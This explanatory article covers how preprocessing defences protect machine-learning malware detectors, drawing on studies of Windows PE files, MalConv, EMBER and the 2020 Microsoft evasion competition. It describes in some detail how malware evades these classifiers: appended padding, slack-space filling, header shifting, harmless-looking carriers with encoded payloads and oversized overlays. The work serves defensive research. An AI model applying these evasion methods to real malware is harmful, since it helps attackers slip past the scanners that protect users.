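# Preprocessing defences against adversarial examples, and the gaps they leave between detector and application

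## How a detector and an application can read the same input differently

Many security products use machine learning to decide whether a file, an image or a piece of text is harmful. Engineers train a model on labelled examples, and the model then labels new inputs. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a model misjudge it, without losing the effect its maker wants. The standard case is a malicious program altered so that a malware scanner labels it harmless, although it still runs as before.

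Preprocessing defences remove parts of the input or rewrite it into a standard form before the model receives it, which is supposed to remove the attacker's alterations. Success depends largely on the detector reading the file the same way as the application that opens it, which is a matter outside machine learning. The two are usually separate programs and can interpret the same file differently.

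### Two routes for one input

A detector is the whole system that produces the label, and it works in stages. Preprocessing changes the input or selects parts of it. For example, it may unpack an archive, drop the white space from a web page or pick out the sections of a program that hold code. Preprocessing that rewrites different forms of the same input into one standard form is usually called normalisation. Feature extraction then turns the preprocessed input into numbers or tokens, and a classifier turns those into a label.

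Information is lost along this chain. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, call the set of real objects (files, images, apps) the problem space and the set of number lists the feature space. They attacked DREBIN, an Android malware detector that reduces an app to a long row of yes-or-no entries, each recording whether the app contains a given permission, web address or component. Different apps can produce the same row, so nobody can tell from the row alone which app it came from.

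The application is the program that finally uses the input, such as an operating system's loader, a PDF reader or an unarchiver. It usually receives the original input rather than the detector's preprocessed copy, and it runs its own parser. The difference between what the detector extracts and what the application processes is called the semantic gap. Jana and Shmatikov applied the term to malware scanners in *Abusing File Processing in Malware Detectors for Fun and Profit*, and Quiring, Pirch and colleagues (2020) extended it to learned detectors in *Against All Odds*.

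Disagreement between parsers is a general problem in software with its own literature. In *A Survey of Parser Differential Anti-Patterns*, Ali and Smith model it as two parsers accepting the same input but building different parse trees, the structures that record which bytes belong to which part. They traced known cases to ordinary causes, including a length field that one parser read as a signed number, unclear rules about where a field ends, and formats with more than one specification. Each parser may look free of bugs on its own. Some disagreements involve malformed inputs that neither parser should have accepted, so a careful reading of the specification would not have predicted them.

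### Three kinds of disagreement

In a simple invented file format, each file starts with a header that holds two numbers, n and k. The application reads the n bytes after the header, adds k to each and uses the results. A file does harm exactly when those results average more than 5. The detector ignores n and k, and flags a file if the mean of all the bytes after the header is above 5.

All four files in the table leave the application with the values 9, 9, 8 and 10, so all are harmful. The third does so only in a version of the application that treats n = 0 as "read to the end". "Stripping" is a preprocessing step that reads n and deletes everything after the n-th byte of content.

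| File | n | k | Bytes after the header | Mean without stripping | Mean with stripping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 0 | 9, 9, 8, 10 | 9 | 9 |
| Bytes appended | 4 | 0 | 9, 9, 8, 10, then twelve 1s | 3 | 9 |
| Length set to zero | 0 | 0 | 9, 9, 8, 10 | 9 | no bytes left |
| Values shifted | 4 | 6 | 3, 3, 2, 4 | 3 | 3 |

The twelve appended 1s are ignored content, which the detector reads but the application does not use. The application stops after four bytes. The detector averages all sixteen bytes, which sum to 48, gets 3 and lets the file through. Stripping the ignored content fixes this completely. Even if the attacker appends a thousand bytes of any value, stripping them returns the mean to 9.

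Setting n to zero produces missed content, which the application uses but the detector does not read or misreads. The stripper follows the older rule, under which n = 0 means no content, so it delivers nothing. The other version of the application reads all four bytes. The stripper closed one gap but created this one, because without it the detector would have computed a mean of 9 and flagged the file.

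Ali and Smith describe a real example of this mismatch from 2020. A security researcher known as Siguza found that several XML parsers in Apple's iOS accepted the same malformed comment but ended it at different places, so one parser skipped text that another read as content. iOS records permissions in XML, which made the difference very useful to an attacker.

The file with shifted values is an example of equivalent rewriting, in which the attacker changes content that the application uses so that it looks different but behaves the same. Nothing in the file is superfluous, the stripper parses all of it correctly, and the mean is still 3. An attacker can do the same to a real program by changing its instructions without changing its behaviour, for example by replacing one kind of loop with another. *Semantics-Aware Malware Detection* (Christodorescu, Jha and colleagues, 2005) attributed the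 same weakness in pattern-matching virus scanners to their purely syntactic method, which compares the form of instructions and ignores their meaning.

### Two conditions on preprocessing

Let A(x) be the part of an input x that the application uses, and p(x) the part that preprocessing passes to the rest of the detector. In the invented format, A(x) is k and the first n bytes of content. The stripper leaves k in place, so p(x) = A(x).

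Ignored content is harmless if the following holds for all inputs x and x′:

A(x) = A(x′) implies p(x) = p(x′).

Under the no-influence condition, two files that differ only in bytes the application ignores must get the same label, because the classifier receives the same input for both. This holds however the classifier was trained, as long as p(x), the preprocessed file, is its only source of information. If a detector strips appended bytes but also gives the classifier the original file size, the ignored bytes can still affect the label.

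Nothing that the application uses is lost if the implication also runs the other way:

p(x) = p(x′) implies A(x) = A(x′).

Preprocessing should lose no useful information (the no-loss condition) and should stop bytes that the application ignores from influencing the detector. Either condition is easy to meet alone. Preprocessing that does nothing loses no information, but it lets every ignored byte through. Replacing every input with the same fixed file removes the influence of those bytes, along with all the information in the input. *Robust and Accurate Authorship Attribution via Program Normalization* (Wang, Alhanahnah and colleagues, 2020) likewise observes that a constant normaliser produces a perfectly robust but useless model.

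The stripper meets both conditions if the application reads exactly n bytes. It fails the no-loss condition if the application treats n = 0 as "read to the end", because a file with n = 0 and content 9, 9, 8, 10 and a file with n = 0 and content 1, 1, 1, 1 both come out empty. The conditions therefore apply to a preprocessing step paired with a specific application, and they can't be used to certify the step in general.

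No single preprocessing function p can suit both versions. For files with n = 0 and k = 0, the older version uses none of the content, so its no-influence condition requires p to give all of these files the same output. The newer version uses all of the content, so its no-loss condition requires p to give them different outputs. A defender who has to protect both versions must preprocess the file separately for each or accept a failure on one of them.

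A classifier can work under a weaker condition than no loss. Preprocessing must never give a harmful input and a harmless one the same output, but the classifier need not be able to reconstruct what the application uses. Suppose a normaliser adds k to every content byte and then sets k to zero. The original file and the file with shifted values then have the same output, although the application uses different bytes from each, so the normaliser has lost information. This loss does no damage because both files are harmful. The empty output for n = 0 is much worse because both harmful and harmless files produce it, and no amount of training can teach a classifier to separate identical inputs.

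The same requirement applies to feature extraction. Wang and colleagues give the example of a ransomware program and a zip tool with the same static feature vector, meaning that the features extracted without running the files have identical values. This overlap is plausible because both kinds of program rewrite a user's files in bulk. A detector given only those features has to guess based on how common each kind of program is, however closely its parser matches the application's.

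### Why equivalent rewriting escapes both conditions

The application uses different bytes in the original file and the one whose values the attacker shifted, so A(x) and A(x′) differ. This pair falls outside the no-influence condition, which covers only pairs for which they agree. The no-loss condition requires preprocessing to produce different outputs for the two files, because the application uses different content in each. A perfectly faithful preprocessing step therefore passes the attacker's change on to the classifier.

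Adding k solved the problem in the invented format because addition is the only operation that the format allows. Wang and colleagues worked out what a general version of that remedy would need. They study authorship attribution, where a model identifies who wrote a piece of source code and an attacker rewrites the code to disguise its origin. They fix a list of permitted rewrites and link any two inputs that a rewrite connects, which sorts the inputs into groups. A classifier is robust on a group exactly when it gives every member the same label. Replacing each input with one fixed representative of its group, both in training and in use, guarantees that any model does so.

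The guarantee can reduce accuracy. If the attacker gains one more rewrite, two groups may merge, and if their most likely labels differ, the model must then be wrong about one of them. The loss can be large when rewrites only work in one direction. In an example from the paper, an attacker can rewrite a rare input, which makes up 2% of the data, into either of two common inputs, but cannot rewrite either of them back. The common inputs have different labels and each make up 49% of the data. Normalisation gives all three inputs the same label and is right at most 49% of the time. A classifier that labels the two common inputs separately reaches 98%, with errors only on the rare input.

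Finding the exact representative also takes a lot of computation, because a group can grow exponentially with the number of rewrites. The practical normaliser of Wang and colleagues applies simplifying rules until none applies, and it covers 35 of the 42 rewrites in the attack they defended against. They left out merging functions into the code that calls them, which can break larger projects, and renaming functions and variables, since names provide much of the evidence about who wrote the code. Even so, they report accuracy on attacked inputs up to 70% higher than undefended models, and 45% higher than adversarial training, which trains the model on attack samples. Training took under 12 hours, compared with more than 20 days for adversarial training. These are good results for a known list of rewrites, but the guarantee does not cover rewrites outside that list.

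Ideally, a malware normaliser would give all programs that behave alike the same form. Programs with the same behaviour do the same harm, so this would never merge a harmful program with a harmless one. But a normaliser that gave two programs the same form exactly when they behave alike could be used to decide whether any two programs are equivalent, and no procedure can do that. For any program P, we can build one program that runs P silently and then prints a word, and another that loops forever and prints nothing. These two programs behave alike exactly when P never finishes. A general test for equivalence would therefore determine whether any given program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for all programs.

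The theorem concerns all programs at once, so a defender can still recognise many equivalent pairs. But it favours the attacker, who only has to apply a rewrite that preserves behaviour by design, while the defender has to recognise the result without knowing which rewrite produced it. Ali and Smith point out a related difficulty with parsers, which is that one can decide whether two of them accept the same language only for some classes of grammar. They cite a proposal by Sassaman and colleagues to keep input formats simple enough to stay within those classes. Few of the formats that malware detectors handle were designed with this goal.

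### Preprocessing as a constraint on the attacker

Pierazzi and colleagues look at the same situation from the attacker's side. An attacker who works with real files cannot move freely in the feature space, and they sort the restrictions into four kinds:

- the changes that the attacker is able to make
- the behaviour that must survive them
- plausibility to a human who inspects the result
- robustness to preprocessing

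They define the last exactly. An altered object z′ is robust if p(z′) = z′ for every preprocessing step p that the attacker expects, meaning that the defender's cleaning leaves it unchanged. (Their paper writes A for the preprocessing step; p avoids confusion with the application.) For behaviour, they require only that the original and the altered object both pass a suite of tests, because equivalence is undecidable in general.

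In the invented format, the stripper can be treated as a preprocessing step that returns a shortened file. It deletes the twelve appended 1s, so that attack is not robust. It leaves the file with shifted values untouched, so that attack is robust. The file with n = 0 shows a limit of the definition. It fails the test because the stripper changes it drastically, yet that change makes the evasion work. An unchanged file is enough for an attack to survive preprocessing, but it is not necessary. Pierazzi and colleagues seem aware of this, since they remark that an attacker can also exploit knowledge of the preprocessing, as in attacks on image resizing. In the extended version of the paper, Cortellazzi, Quiring and colleagues (2025) replace robustness to preprocessing with "absent artifacts" in the list of constraints.

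Each preprocessing step that the defender adds constrains the attacker by ruling out some attacks, but the attacker can still search among the rest. Quiring and colleagues describe the aim of closing the semantic gap in similar terms, as forcing the attacker to change code that the program uses. This is harder because a careless change breaks the program, and the extra edits that keep it running alter other features in ways that the attacker cannot fully predict.

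Pierazzi and colleagues compared eleven attacks, including their own, and found that three had not explicitly considered any preprocessing. In their comparison, an attack that appends bytes to Windows programs was not robust to the removal of redundant bytes.

In their own attack, they took pieces of code from harmless Android apps and inserted them into malicious ones, behind conditions that are always false, so the new code never runs. A step that deletes unreachable code ought to remove this ignored content, so they chose conditions whose outcome is hard to determine by static analysis. In experiments on about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018, every altered malicious app evaded the detector it targeted, either DREBIN or a hardened version of it, excluding apps on which their code-transplanting tool crashed. Inserting the code took less than 100 seconds in most cases. A detector that met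 the no-influence condition would have stopped the attack, but meeting it requires determining which instructions a program never reaches, which is also undecidable in general.

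## Appended bytes and unused space in Windows programs

Windows programs are the best-studied case of ignored content. Their file format allows bytes that never affect how the program runs, but many detectors read those bytes too.

### Where a PE file has room

Windows programs use the Portable Executable (PE) format. The loader, the part of Windows that starts a program, copies the contents of a PE file into memory as the file's headers direct. The file has these parts, in order:

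- the DOS header and a very short DOS program, which only prints a message that the file cannot run under DOS
- the main headers, which give the type of processor, the space reserved for headers and the location of tables such as the import table, a list of the Windows functions that the program uses
- the section table, which gives each section's name, its position in the file and its place in memory
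- the sections, which hold code, data and constants
- the overlay, meaning any bytes after the last section

Most files don't need an overlay, and the loader doesn't map it into memory, so an attacker can append anything there without changing how the program starts.

The file also has unused space between its sections, called slack space. Each section has to start at a multiple of a fixed block size, so the compiler fills the end of the previous one with zeros. With 512-byte blocks, a section with 1,300 bytes of content takes up 1,536 bytes in the file, and the last 236 are filler.

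The DOS header has a little more space that an attacker can use. *Adversarial EXEmples* (Demetrio, Coull and colleagues, 2020) reports that a modern loader needs only two of the header's fields, so an attacker can overwrite the others. An attacker can also add a new section and list it in the section table. The loader maps this section like any other, but no instruction in the program has to use it.

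### How unused bytes reach the score

MalConv is a neural network that labels PE files from their raw bytes, without parsing them. It reads up to 2 MB, truncating longer files and padding shorter ones with a special token. It represents each byte as eight numbers, divides the file into up to 4,195 windows of 500 bytes, and applies 128 filters to every window. For each filter, it keeps only the strongest response anywhere in the file (max pooling). The last layers compute the score from these 128 responses.

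Suppose a filter responds to the three windows of a small file with 0.2, 0.7 and 0.4. MalConv keeps only the highest, 0.7. An appended window with a response of 0.5 changes nothing, but one with 0.9 replaces the 0.7. Apart from small effects at the old end of the file, appended bytes can therefore raise a filter's result but never lower it. An attacker can exploit this because the last layers treat high results from some filters as signs of harmless software. Max pooling also discards the position of the response, so a window in the overlay counts as much as one in the code. *Exploring Adversarial Examples in Malware Detection* (Suciu, Coull and Johns, 2018) identified this as a significant weakness of the architecture.

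EMBER is a public dataset of 1.1 million PE files with a fixed list of expert-designed features, and its developers supply a model made of decision trees. The version that Demetrio and colleagues tested has 2,381 features. Many describe the program's structure, such as its imports and sections, which appending bytes doesn't change. Others, such as histograms of byte values and statistics on readable strings, summarise the whole file, so appended bytes can change them. If 5% of the bytes in a 100,000-byte program have a certain value, appending 100,000 bytes with other values halves that share to 2.5%. Appended text also raises the string counts.

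Both detectors break the no-influence condition, since two files that differ only in their overlays can get different scores.

### Padding and slack attacks from 2018 to 2020

In *Adversarial Malware Binaries* (2018), Kolosnjaji and colleagues demonstrated the problem on MalConv by appending bytes to malicious programs. They chose the byte values using the model's gradient, which shows how to change each input number to lower the score. Because a byte has only 256 possible values, the attack first shifts the byte's numerical representation and then picks a real byte close to the result, which loses some of the effect.

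The victim model in the earlier study had a small training set, and Suciu and colleagues wanted to know whether the result would hold for one as large as a commercial product's. They compared three versions of MalConv. Mini was trained on 8,598 files, a set modelled on the earlier study's, another version on the 900,000 training files of EMBER, and Full on 12.5 million files, largely from commercial sources. For each version, they picked 400 malicious files that the model detected and measured the evasion rate, which is the share it labelled harmless after the attack.

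| Content added or changed | Mini | EMBER | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 random bytes appended | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10,000 bytes appended from the start of harmless programs | 9% | 2% | 1% |
| 10,000 bytes appended, chosen with one gradient step | 1% | 33% | 71% |
| Slack bytes changed with one gradient step (best result) | not tested | 15% | 28% |

The best-trained model was the easiest to evade with gradient-based attacks. Suciu and colleagues think it had learned more about sequences of bytes, which made a single gradient step more informative. The Mini model overfitted badly, with 73% accuracy on the large test set against 89% for Full, and they attribute its odd results to this. Studies that test attacks on a few thousand files can evidently overstate or understate how well those attacks work.

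Slack bytes were scarcer, averaging about 2,000 per file, but more effective per byte. On the Full model, changing about 1,000 slack bytes gave an evasion rate of 27%, compared with roughly 20% for the same number of appended bytes. A slack byte shares its 500-byte window with real program content, so the attacker can alter an existing response instead of building a whole window from scratch.

Suciu and colleagues could not replicate the original gradient attack. None of the samples from their own version evaded detection, and they could not confirm the earlier study's success rates of up to 15% for random bytes. One known difference between the two studies is that Kolosnjaji and colleagues filled short files with zeros instead of a special token. However, Demetrio and colleagues later found the attack quite effective against MalConv when it added about 10 KB. The weakness seems real, but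 the size of the effect depends a lot on the set-up.

Demetrio and colleagues compared padding with several other attacks on six detectors, all set to raise a false alarm on 0.1% of harmless files. MalConv detected 92% of the malware in the EMBER test set, and the decision trees detected 96%. The other four detectors were variants of a deeper network developed by Jeffrey Johns and Scott Coull. The two variants trained on EMBER detected 93% and 95% of the same malware, and the two trained on 16.3 million proprietary files detected 49% and 50%. The team used 104 malicious programs for the attacks.

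Padding barely affected the deeper networks because they read only the first 100 KB of a file, which excludes anything appended to a longer program. This cut-off accidentally acts as overlay removal, but it also excludes any program code beyond 100 KB.

The decision trees resisted every attack except GAMMA, which appends content from harmless programs and queries the detector to find a mixture that works. Bytes chosen by gradient to fool the neural networks did not affect the trees. Such bytes change only a few of EMBER's features, and much of the rest are imports and header properties.

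### Attacks that move the headers or sections

Demetrio and colleagues also introduced attacks, including Extend and Shift, that put the new bytes elsewhere. Extend enlarges the DOS header region and fills the added space. Shift moves the sections further back in the file and fills the gap before the first one. In both cases, the attacker adjusts the headers so that Windows can still load the program.

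Overlay removal has no effect on either attack. It uses the section table to find where the last section ends and deletes everything after that point, but both attacks add their bytes before it. A stricter rule that deletes everything the loader doesn't map into memory would remove the bytes added by Shift, which lie in a gap that no section covers, but not those added by Extend, because Windows maps the headers, including the enlarged DOS header.

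Setting the added bytes to zero would not fully undo these attacks, which also push the real headers or the program's code later in the file. Demetrio and colleagues suspect that the deeper networks had learned to expect certain content at certain positions. A normaliser would also have to move everything back into a standard layout.

When the attacker could use the model's gradient, Extend worked against all the neural networks and Shift against all except MalConv. On the deeper networks, the changes amounted to about 2% of the bytes that each network reads. Shift failed against MalConv because the model's gradient was mostly zero in the region that Shift fills, but a version that only queried the model and tried random variations succeeded. The decision trees stayed stable under both attacks.

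Demetrio and colleagues conclude that a defender has to know about a manipulation before deciding what to clean, so each new one works until someone discovers it. This is convincing for a cleaner that works from a list of known hiding places. A cleaner that keeps only what the loader uses, and rewrites it in a fixed layout, would also stop undiscovered manipulations of this kind. Its weakness is that it has to match the loader exactly.

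### Three cleaning steps and what they cost

Abusnaina, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Burning the Adversarial Bridges*, measured how much cleaning helps and what it costs. They trained detectors on 6,000 malicious files from 2017 to 2019 and 6,000 harmless ones, and tested them on 3,000 malicious files from 2020 and 2,817 harmless ones. Their preprocessing has three steps:

1. Padding removal works out from the section table where the program ends and deletes the padding after that point.
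2. Software stripping removes header and debugging information that the program does not need to run.
3. Byte resetting overwrites the space between sections with a fixed value such as zero.

They trained a separate model for each form of preprocessing, so that training and test files were cleaned the same way. Then they attacked the malicious test files in four ways: stripping the headers, appending bytes from Windows system files, filling the slack space with random values, and adding sections from Windows system files until each program had ten.

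The table gives the percentage of malware detected when the detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless files. The byte image model converts a file to a greyscale picture, with one pixel per byte, and classifies the picture.

| Detector | Cleaning | No attack | Headers stripped | Bytes appended | Slack randomised | Sections added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER | none | 54.5 | 7.3 | 2.4 | 52.9 | 30.7 |
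| EMBER | all three steps | 24.5 | 24.5 | 24.5 | 5.7 | 17.5 |
| MalConv | none | 46.9 | 27.4 | 47.9 | 46.6 | 31.2 |
| MalConv | all three steps | 40.8 | 40.8 | 40.8 | 40.8 | 31.5 |
| Byte image | none | 52.2 | 46.5 | 0.8 | 52.3 | 31.6 |
| Byte image | all three steps | 45.5 | 45.5 | 45.5 | 45.5 | 42.1 |

The detection rates are low even without an attack, partly because the team had removed near-duplicate malware from the data. With appended bytes, EMBER and the byte image model detected almost no malware. The bytes had no effect on MalConv, which fits Suciu and colleagues' finding that content copied from harmless programs rarely helps malware evade a well-trained MalConv.

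With all three steps, most of the attacked columns match the "no attack" column exactly because the no-influence condition holds. Any other appended bytes would give the same result, including bytes that an attacker had optimised against the defence.

EMBER's result for randomised slack is an exception. Its detection rate falls from 24.5% to 5.7%, although the third step should have erased every random byte. Abusnaina and colleagues write that resetting eliminates this attack, but they do not explain the figure. Either some random bytes still reached EMBER's features or the table contains an error. At a false alarm rate of 3%, the drop is much smaller, from 36.3% to 34.8%.

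At a false alarm rate of 1%, EMBER detects less than half as much unaltered malware as before. Abusnaina and colleagues call the loss of performance slight, which is fair for the area under the curve (the chance that a random malicious file scores higher than a random harmless one), since it falls only from 91.2% to 87.8%. But the detection rate at 1% false alarms is more relevant to a scanner on people's computers, where false alarms have to be rare.

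Most of this loss in detection comes from software stripping. Stripping alone lowers EMBER's detection of unaltered malware from 54.5% to 33.2%, while padding removal alone lowers it to 50.6% and byte resetting alone lowers it to 53.0%. Malware of the same type and period often shares header information, so that information is useful evidence until attackers change it, which is easy to do.

Whether a cleaning step improves overall detection depends on how much malware uses the trick it counters. Without cleaning, EMBER detects 54.5% of unaltered malware and 2.4% of padded malware. If q is the share of malware with padding, the expected detection rate is 54.5 − 52.1q. With padding removal, the rate is 50.6% for both kinds, so removal improves detection once q exceeds about 7%. For software stripping, the rates are 54.5% and 7.3% without the step and 33.2% for both kinds with it, which gives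 a threshold of about 45%. On these figures, padding removal is easy to justify, but stripping is not unless the defender expects most attackers to learn of the weakness and use it.

The test may understate the defence's drawbacks because all the harmless files came from default installations of Windows. It therefore included no software from other publishers and no downloaded installers, which often depend on their overlays.

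### Why added sections need another remedy

None of the three steps removes an added section. The section is listed in the section table, the loader maps it into memory, and it may contain executable code, so a cleaner that follows the headers treats it as part of the program.

Deleting these bytes safely would require proof that the program never uses them. Abusnaina and colleagues note that this takes either deep analysis of the program's control and data flow or running the program under observation, and that both are too slow for a scanner on an ordinary computer. The harmless code that Pierazzi and colleagues transplanted into Android apps posed the same problem.

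Cleaning still helped the byte image model, which recovered to 42.1% against added sections. MalConv gained almost nothing, and EMBER did worse with cleaning than without it. Abusnaina and colleagues therefore built a different detector. It computes features for each section separately, so that a new section cannot dilute the features of existing ones. It combines these with monotonic features, which added content can increase but not decrease. With all three cleaning steps, it detected 51.7% of unaltered malware and 51.3% of malware with added sections.

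The defence remains vulnerable to packing, in which a small program carries the original in compressed or encrypted form and restores it in memory at run time. Packing rewrites content that the program uses, so neither cleaning the file nor computing separate features for each section can reverse it.

### Programs that read their own overlay

Removing a program's overlay can delete data that the program needs. The loader doesn't use the overlay, but a running program can open its own file on disk and read any part of it. Installers and self-extracting archives commonly work this way, with a small program at the front that unpacks the compressed files stored behind it.

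For such a program, the content that the application uses, A(x), includes the overlay, so deleting the overlay breaks the no-loss condition. Two installers made with the same tool can contain almost the same program code and differ mainly in the files they carry. If one carries a word processor and the other carries malware, removing the overlays leaves two nearly identical files. No classifier can then tell which one carried the malware, as with the empty outputs in the invented format.

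Some malware arrives in installers. SonicWall's *GuLoader Brings the Noise — and the Obfuscation* describes a sample of GuLoader, a program that installs other malware and steals information, packaged with the installer tool NSIS. Analysts unpacked it with an ordinary archive program and found many files of different types in nested folders. NSIS normally stores such files after the installer's own code, where a simple overlay remover would delete them.

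A safer design separates the overlay from the program instead of discarding it. The program classifier receives the file without its overlay, and the detector examines the overlay separately, unpacking it if it has a known installer format. The detector can discard long runs of a single byte value, since they can't conceal a payload. Examining the overlay gives the attacker back some freedom, because it adds another detector that they can try to mislead. PEberus, which Quiring and colleagues entered in the 2020 Microsoft evasion competition, also had to deal with overlays and slack space.

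Cleaning can also remove or invalidate a program's digital signature, which lets Windows check who published the program and whether anyone has changed it since. The signature normally sits at the end of the file, after the last section, and the loader does not map it into memory. A cleaner that deletes everything past that section therefore deletes the signature too. Resetting slack bytes or header fields leaves the signature in place but invalidates it, because the signature covers a digest, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents, and the cleaned file no longer matches it.

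Abusnaina and colleagues list certificate information among the features that an attacker cannot change at will, so it is worth keeping. The detector can check the signature on the original file, before any cleaning, and pass the result to the classifier separately. This departs slightly from the no-influence condition, because bytes that the loader ignores now affect the label. The risk is small if the detector counts only valid signatures from trusted publishers, which an attacker can remove but cannot forge without the publisher's private key. The presence of a certificate alone is weak evidence that a file is safe. The GuLoader sample, for example, had a certificate that had expired and gave a nonexistent email address.

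### Import-only detection and oversized files in 2026

A detector can also leave unused bytes out of its classifier's input. *Delphi Scanner* (Brahimi, Cohadon and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector whose classifier receives only the names of the Windows functions in a program's import table, in order, up to a limit of 512. The overlay, slack space and DOS header therefore cannot affect the score. On a test set of about 38,000 files, the detector labelled 95.35% correctly and detected 94.68% of the malware. On 5,647 newer samples from MalwareBazaar, a public malware collection, it detected 89.13%.

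Brahimi and colleagues also tested three manipulations on 100 files each. The scanner detected 97.85% of the files with an extended DOS header region, 97.01% of those with bytes added to existing sections, and 95.00% of those with harmless functions added to the import table. They did not test overlays (bytes appended to the end of the file), but these should make no difference as long as the parser finds the import table.

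The first two results show little more than that the parser works, because neither manipulation changes the imports. The third is the real test because it changes the imports, which the classifier reads. Brahimi and colleagues report a loss of only 0.35 percentage points, but this compares the share of malware detected (95.00%) with the overall accuracy (95.35%), which also counts harmless files. They don't report how many of the same files the scanner detected before the change, so the true loss is unknown. Some of the percentages are also impossible with exactly 100 files. They don't describe trying to choose added functions that would mislead this particular model, so an adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence, might do much better.

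Because the scanner reads so little of each file, it misses more content. Brahimi and colleagues took 106 malicious programs packed with UPX, a common packing tool, and unpacked a copy of each. The scanner detected 97.16% of the unpacked copies and 92.08% of the packed ones. A packed program's import table lists only the functions the unpacking code needs, which hides those the real program uses. UPX is a mild test, since anyone can reverse it with the same tool. Malware that looks up all its functions at run time would be harder still to detect, and Brahimi and colleagues call this the most significant open problem for their method.

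Attackers outside the laboratory use overlays more crudely. *GoFlateLoader*, Krejsa's report for the security company Gen, describes a malicious program with an overlay so large that most samples are between 700 and 950 MB. The program decodes a second piece of malware, usually one that steals passwords and other data, and runs it in memory. Unlike almost all such programs, it doesn't check for debuggers or virtual machines. Gen counted more than 33,000 users protected from the program by its products since April 2026.

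The overlay consists of zeros in most samples and random bytes in some. It serves to push the file past scanners' size limits, not to shift a classifier's score. Security products often limit the size of the files they scan in depth, to avoid slowing down the computer, and may check larger files only superficially. VirusTotal, a service that runs uploaded files through many scanners, accepts files of up to 650 MB. The samples are consistently just above this limit, which Krejsa takes as a strong sign that the attackers had VirusTotal in mind. The victim still downloads only a small archive, because a long run of zeros compresses to a tiny fraction of its length. Many of these archives also have a password, which the download page displays separately, so a scanner can't easily look inside.

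Removing the overlay would solve the size problem. GoFlateLoader keeps its encoded payload in an ordinary data section, so the program does not need the overlay. A cleaner can find where the last section ends by reading the headers and section table, without loading the hundreds of megabytes that follow. But the cleaner has to run before the size check. Delphi Scanner rejects any file above 100 MB before parsing it, so it would reject a typical GoFlateLoader sample without classifying it, even though its classifier ignores the overlay.

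## The 2020 Microsoft evasion competition

In most of the experiments so far, the researchers who ran the attack also set up the detector. In 2020, Microsoft and several security companies held a contest in which attackers had to defeat defences that other people had built.

### Rules for defenders and attackers

Microsoft's *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2020 Invites Researchers to Defend and Attack* (2020) announced a defender stage in June and July and an attacker stage in August and September. A defence qualified if it flagged at most 1% of harmless files, detected at least 90% of malware and returned a result for each file within five seconds.

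The attackers received 50 working malicious programs and had to alter them so that the detectors labelled them harmless. The detectors returned only "harmful" or "harmless", without a score, so an attacker couldn't tell whether a failed change had brought the file closer to evasion. Each altered program also had to leave the same traces as the original in a sandbox, an isolated environment that runs a file and records what it does. Every program that got past a detector earned a point, and the number of queries decided ties.

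About 60 people registered, but the organisers received only two valid defences, according to CUJO AI's *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2020 Results and Behind the Scenes*, written by one of the organisers. Quiring and colleagues submitted PEberus, and a team from the Federal University of Paraná in Brazil submitted a detector called needforspeed. The organisers added a model of decision trees trained on EMBER as a third target, so the maximum score was 150 points. They also limited files to 2 MB, which ruled out huge overlays like GoFlateLoader's.

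During the last five days of the contest, a bug made the behaviour check accept every altered file, even those that crashed. The organisers noticed only after they had named a winner, and the corrected ranking put the Brazilian team first.

### How PEberus combined its defences

The cleaning steps that Abusnaina and colleagues tested delete unused bytes. PEberus also used such bytes as evidence of tampering, checking for filled slack space, large overlays and duplicate sections. An attacker may use any of these to hold added harmless content, and compilers normally leave slack space empty.

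These checks deliberately break the no-influence condition, because they let bytes that the loader ignores change the label. The attacker gains little from this if those bytes can only make a file look more malicious. The checks can flag harmless programs with unusual layouts, such as installers with large overlays, so the 1% limit on false alarms restricts how strict they can be.

PEberus also truncated its input at the virtual size, which is the space that content takes up in memory after loading, so bytes that exist only on disk never reached the classifiers.

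Several classifiers checked the file, and any one of them could flag it. Suppose that three classifiers each miss 20% of the attack files. If their misses are independent, only 0.8% of the files evade all three (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If they all miss the same files, 20% evade all three, the same as with one classifier. Adding classifiers can also increase false alarms. Three classifiers that each flag 0.3% of harmless files may together flag up to 0.9%, which is close to the contest's limit.

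The last component was a memory of earlier queries. Attackers often submit many versions of a program until one passes, and a detector that classifies each file in isolation can't recognise such a series.

### Results and attacker knowledge

PEberus won the defender stage and needforspeed came second, as CUJO AI reports. The ranking depended on how well each defence withstood the attackers.

But the attackers didn't know the three detectors equally well. Everyone had a copy of the EMBER model. Needforspeed's developers, who were the most successful attackers, knew their own detector, while only the team that built PEberus knew that one. The Brazilian team found the better-known detectors easier to evade, so some of PEberus's lead may come from secrecy. Its design probably contributed too, because the Brazilian team's first attack used the same kind of change on all three detectors and had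 very different results.

*No Need to Teach New Tricks to Old Malware* (Ceschin, Botacin and colleagues, 2020) describes that team's attacks step by step. The table shows how many of the 50 programs evaded each detector.

| Change to the malware | EMBER model | Needforspeed | PEberus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless strings and random bytes appended | 36 | 8 | 0 |
| Program placed inside a harmless-looking carrier | 50 | 50 | 21 |
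| The same, with the inner program encoded | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Appending content raised the share of harmless-looking features in the EMBER model, as it did in the padding experiments. It never worked against PEberus, possibly because of the overlay check, the truncation or one of the classifiers.

The carrier is a new program that stores the original malware as data, then writes it to disk and starts it when the carrier runs. Every sample evaded the EMBER model this way. Needforspeed was harder to fool because it relies heavily on the names of imported functions, and some of the carrier's imports are common in malware. The team therefore added many unused imports to the carrier, copied from a harmless Windows program. The carrier ignores these imports when it runs, and overlay removal leaves them in place. When the added functions were chosen to suit needforspeed, all 50 programs evaded it.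 Delphi Scanner, which reads only imports, could be attacked the same way.

Another contestant experimented with digital signatures, which are also ignored content. According to CUJO AI, the organisers' guideline had recommended this technique to attackers.

### Why encoding the payload defeated PEberus

With the malware stored unchanged inside the carrier, PEberus still detected 29 of the 50 programs. Ceschin and colleagues reasoned that the detector must be responding to something in the embedded file, since the carriers were otherwise nearly identical. They then encoded the embedded file with a simple reversible transformation, which the carrier undid at run time, and all 50 programs evaded detection.

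This is equivalent rewriting, like the shifted values in the invented format, with the carrier's decoding routine in place of k. The program uses the encoded bytes, so a cleaner that deletes them deletes the malware and leaves the classifier with an empty carrier. If the cleaner keeps them, the classifier receives data without the old patterns.

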